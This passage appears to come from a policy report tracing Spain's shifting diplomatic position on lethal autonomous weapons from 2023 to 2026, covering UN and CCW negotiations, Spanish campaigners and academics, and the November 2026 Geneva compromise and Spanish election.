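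Spain probably did not initiate the communiqué, which echoes one from a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments that Costa Rica had hosted a month earlier. Of the 22 countries, 19 are Latin American, and Spain would have had to break with them to stay out. Rodriguez and Martins had chosen Spain and Portugal for their project partly because of the two countries' influence on the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of the global South, but in this case the Latin American countries seem to have influenced Spain.

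Font does not credit the centre with the change in Spain's position. She told Xarxanet that ten years of talks had produced only an agreement to reflect, and that none of the industrialised countries developing the technology, including all the Western ones, wanted limits on it. Her mention of a General Assembly debate suggests that she was speaking in late 2023 or later. If so, she was wrong about Spain's official position. She also criticised new European Union funds for military research, which Spain's arms industry could draw on, so perhaps she gave little weight to a summit communiqué from the Spanish government. But if she had believed that she helped to change Spain's position, she would probably have said so.

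On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and Spain sent a reply of about half a page on 23 May 2024. Spain endorsed the guiding principles the Group of Governmental Experts had agreed in 2019, under which any use of autonomous weapons must comply with international law. It favoured the two-tier approach "together with other like-minded countries", which it did not name. It also cited the AI strategy its defence ministry had approved in July 2023, which requires "clear human oversight" so that somebody is accountable.

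This was more cautious than the communiqué. Spain mentioned neither a treaty nor meaningful human control, though it had endorsed both in Santo Domingo. Oversight is weaker than control, because an officer can oversee an attack just by watching it on a screen. The ministry's wording addresses Font's worry about who answers for an error, but not her demand that a person decide on the attack.

Automated Decision Research nevertheless lists Spain as a supporter of a binding instrument. Its summary of Spain's reply doesn't justify this, and it lists Sweden, which also backed the two-tier approach, as undeclared. The Santo Domingo communiqué, which the UN report reproduces with a date one day after Spain's reply, most likely explains the difference. The communiqué is a fair basis for counting Spain as a supporter, but not as an active one. The Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026, and Norway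 and Bulgaria asked for a new protocol to the CCW, but Spain's reply suggested neither a date nor a forum for negotiations.

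## 2025 and 2026: Spain and the campaign as the UN talks reached a decision

### The working paper of November 2025

Spain's 2024 reply to the Secretary-General did not say where states should negotiate on autonomous weapons. But in November 2025, Spain and 41 other members of the CCW put their names to a working paper in which they declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted the paper for the group, and two observers of the convention, Kiribati and Thailand, associated themselves with it. The group addressed the paper to the annual meeting, but the United Nations (2025) dated it 26 November, twelve days after that meeting ended.

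The 42 states wanted to base negotiations on the expert group's rolling text, which followed the two-tier approach. They considered the text unfinished but sufficient. They expected to resolve their remaining differences before the group's mandate ended in 2026 and proposed to settle any that were left during the negotiations. They also credited the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations with improving the text, but did not name any of the non-governmental organisations.

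The paper refers to "an instrument" without calling it legally binding, so it does not commit Spain to a binding one. It gives the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as an example, so the natural reading is a new protocol. But a government that preferred a political declaration could also have signed. France and Germany, which had once proposed such a declaration, both signed, and leaving out "legally binding" probably made it easier for them to join. For Spain, the wording was weaker than that of the 2023 Santo Domingo communiqué, which 14 of the paper's signatories had also endorsed.

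In 2018 and 2019 the international coalition had named twelve states that did not support negotiating a treaty. Five of them, Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden, signed the 2025 paper. Britain, the only other European Union member among the twelve, had since left the Union. It is therefore hard to explain Spain's move by anything particular to Spain, such as its own campaigners. A shift in European diplomacy is the simpler explanation, although campaigners in several countries may have contributed to it.

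Spain's wording also changed again. It had spoken of "meaningful" human control in 2018, "sufficient" control in 2020 and "clear human oversight" in 2024. The 42 states now saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Appropriate" and "judgement" are close to the wording of the 2012 US directive, which Noel Sharkey had criticised as unexplained. There is a good case for "context-appropriate", because a weapon over an empty sea needs less supervision than one over a town. But each army will decide for itself what the context requires unless a treaty lists the requirements.

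Spain had also worked on this question in a smaller group of eleven European states, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists their working paper on the "human element". Eleven other governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Poland, proposed draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on the existing laws of war. None of these other governments signed the November paper. Spain's NATO allies were therefore divided, so loyalty to them no longer gave Spain a clear reason to hold back.

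Spain was not demanding a preventive ban. It supported a two-tier approach, which allows some autonomous weapons under conditions. *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025), an article in Fundación Telefónica's magazine Telos, wrongly lists Spain among the states demanding a ban. Spain was very probably one of the 164 countries that voted for the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025, since the resolution asked for little that Spain had not supported a few days earlier. But a country could vote for the resolution and still oppose a ban.

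### From a draft definition to a two-year deadline

The expert group met again from 2 to 6 March 2026, with delegations from 128 states. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stressed that a binding framework was urgent. States broadly agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but specific standards "remain virtually non-existent", according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026). Existing law, which some governments consider sufficient, gives a commander general principles but no specific rule on how long a weapon may circle over a town. The law faculty already doubted that states would meet the UN's timetable, which required them to adopt a binding instrument by the end of the year.

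It is unclear what the Spanish delegation said in March or at the meetings in September and November, so the working paper remains the best guide to Spain's position during the year.

On 25 August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to start negotiating binding prohibitions and restrictions by the end of the year. Radiocable's *La ONU urge regular las armas autónomas antes de que puedan decidir* (2026) reported the appeal to a Spanish audience and quoted Mary Wareham, speaking for Stop Killer Robots, who asked whether the current laws of war are fit for purpose when they were written for humans and not for machines.

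By 11 September the states had reached a preliminary agreement on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which was progress after twelve years without a shared definition. But technology experts were critical, Morales (2026) reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, an article for the Spanish online newspaper *Público*. Her headline summarises their complaint that the UN had defined the weapons but diluted the control over them, and that there were no red lines.

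Progress on the definition may have made it harder to agree on control. A government that owns missile defences can accept a wide definition if the duties attached to it are light, but if they are strict it will want a narrower one that excludes its own weapons. Negotiators who need everyone's consent will be tempted to settle the definition first and then soften the duties until nobody objects. A text without red lines would also be a poor result for Spain, because it would lack the outright prohibitions that form the first tier of the two-tier approach Spain had endorsed, leaving only regulation.

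The deciding conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV urged governments to agree on stricter rules to stop machines from making life-or-death decisions without human intervention, according to Euronews' *Países debaten en la ONU si abrir negociaciones sobre robots asesinos* (2026). The talks lasted into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They ended in a compromise that gave countries two years to propose regulations that "could be legally binding, but could also be optional", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

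About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the final text, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Judging by what it had signed in 2023 and 2025, Spain was probably among the 100.

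The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News, described efforts to establish rules as having "run aground". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems closer to the truth, because states had spent years discussing whether to develop rules at all and now have a deadline for developing them. However, the same governments can object again in 2028, and two more years of drafting will not by themselves give Russia a reason to change its mind.

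Spain did not do badly by the standard of the working paper. It had asked for work on an instrument within the CCW without insisting that the instrument be binding, and the decision also leaves that point open. But the result clearly falls short of the communiqué of Santo Domingo, so campaigners who want to hold the Spanish government to its word should quote the communiqué.

### Pere Brunet's article and the centre's other work

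While the diplomats were drafting, Pere Brunet of the Centre Delàs wrote about military AI for *Mètode*, a science journal of the University of Valencia. *Science without a conscience. Technology at war's service* (Brunet, 2025) classifies military AI systems by the role people play in an attack. People "in the loop" use the software for analysis and make the decisions themselves. People "on the loop" supervise a system that carries out the attack independently. When people are "out of the loop", the system conducts the whole attack without them. Brunet calls only this last kind a lethal autonomous weapons system.

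Brunet describes the middle case in two ways. In one passage, operators have a limited time to stop the attack, and in another they must approve it beforehand. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, the weapon attacks under the first rule and holds fire under the second. Treaty drafters would have to choose between them, and "human supervision", a phrase he also uses, could mean either.

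His main example is Gaza, where he argues that automation bias contributed to the enormous number of civilian casualties. The Israeli systems he names, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, support decisions about attacks. They are not autonomous weapons by his own classification, because decision-support systems cannot operate with people out of the loop. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not have covered them. The example is a better argument for the coalition's decision in 2025 to take up systems that propose targets than for such a treaty.

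Brunet explains that engineers measure a weapon's precision by drawing a circle around the aiming point that is just large enough to contain half of the projectiles. For laser-guided bombs, the radius is usually between 6 and 30 metres, so half of the bombs land farther away than that. This measures only how close a weapon lands to its aiming point, not whether the software chose the right target.

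Some of his other evidence is weaker. He writes that civilians made up 60 to 75% of casualties in the Second World War and 90% in more recent conflicts, and connects this to new robotic weapons. He cites no source, and the 90% figure was already circulating in the 1990s, before any army used armed drones, so it can hardly be evidence of what robotic weapons have done.

He also contrasts open science with the secrecy of the arms industry, and calls "military science" a contradiction in terms. That is an exaggeration, but secrecy matters for the dispute over error rates, because outsiders can't check test results if manufacturers and armies keep them secret.

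In the article, Brunet discusses autonomous weapons as part of a wider case against militarism. He cites estimates that armed forces produce 4 to 8% of global emissions, and he wants governments to spend on decent living standards instead of arms. He insists that humans must keep control at all times, but he does not discuss the Geneva talks and mentions Spain only as one of the countries that use the American MQ-9 drone. *Els sistemes tecnològics a les guerres i als conflictes actuals*, an undated article in Catalan under his full surname, Brunet Crosa, covers many of the same weapons as well as cyberwar.

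There is little record of the centre's other work on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026. Its 2026 annual conference was about Palestine and global militarisation, and could have covered military AI, since Brunet uses Gaza as an example. It is unclear whether the centre commented on the September text or the November decision.

### The Barcelona academics in Geneva

The involvement of academics at the Autonomous University of Barcelona is better documented. Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez attended the March session in Geneva as an accredited ICRAC observer, with Abdulkarim Baybah, a doctoral candidate. They represented ICRAC and the university's Manuel Ballbé Chair in Human Security and Global Law. Rodríguez Álvarez had co-written the Centre Delàs's 2019 report, but he did not represent the centre in Geneva. The university names ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots as the chair's allies and does not mention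 the centre.

Rodríguez Álvarez helped prepare ICRAC's proposals and argue for them. ICRAC wanted states, at a minimum, to prohibit systems that cannot guarantee adequate human control, require meaningful human judgement in the others, and provide for transparency and accountability. This is close to the two-tier approach Spain supports. He may still prefer the complete prohibition he wanted in 2022, but campaigners have to work with the draft states are discussing if they want to influence it.

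ICRAC also asked for a legal standard under which the selection of targets remains a human responsibility "in all circumstances". Read strictly, this goes much further, because it would forbid missile defences that select their own targets in automatic mode, unless switching the system on counts as selecting them. The governments that own such defences would insist on that exception, and the campaigners would then have to stop it from covering all other autonomous weapons.

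In June 2026 the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE interviewed a Roser Martínez, almost certainly Roser Martínez Quirante, at an international seminar on security and defence in Toledo. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP republished the interview as *Os dados são o novo petróleo da guerra, dos drones, dos algoritmos* ("Data is the new oil of war, of drones, of algorithms", 2026) and introduced her as a delegate to the UN for the convention. This could suggest that she represents Spain, but she spoke at the UN for ICRAC in 2018 and most likely still attends in that role. The campaign usually addressed university audiences, and a defence seminar is a good place for a campaigner to meet people who might influence the government's instructions.

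### The election of 29 November 2026

Eight days after the Geneva decision, Spain voted in an early general election. With 99% of the votes counted, the right-wing parties had 184 of the 350 seats in Congress, eight more than a majority, and the governing Socialists had 116, according to *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (People's Daily, 2026). The conservative People's Party came first, although it and the Socialists both lost support compared with 2023. In *Claves del 29N*, Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán (2026) credit the rise of VOX with returning the right to power.

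The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, resigned as Socialist leader the next day and stayed on as caretaker, according to Inquisitr's *Pedro Sánchez quits as Socialist leader after People's Party and Vox win* (2026). Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the People's Party will succeed him if his party and VOX form a coalition when the new parliament meets in December. PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain's national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026) described a coalition agreement as widely expected.

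It is unclear whether any party took a position on autonomous weapons during the campaign, or whether the outgoing parliament debated them in 2025 or 2026. Any motion still pending lapsed when the parliament was dissolved. VOX's 2021 motion is still the best evidence of its view, and a VOX minister could defend Spain's two-tier position without contradicting that motion.

Right-wing governments elsewhere have also backed this position. In November 2025 nationalist parties led the governments of Italy and Hungary and belonged to Finland's coalition, and all three countries joined Spain in the working paper. To reverse course, a new Spanish government would have to leave this European group. It might want to, since VOX is close to Donald Trump, whose administration opposes binding rules. But it could more easily keep Spain's name on the joint papers and put less effort into the talks, which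 campaigners would find harder to notice and criticise.

The centre will need new contacts on parliament's defence committee. Its case against military spending is unlikely to appeal to the People's Party or VOX, but the argument that commanders must stay in control of their weapons might. The two years for developing rules end in November 2028, and a parliament elected in 2026 can sit until 2030, so the incoming government will probably write Spain's instructions for the whole period.
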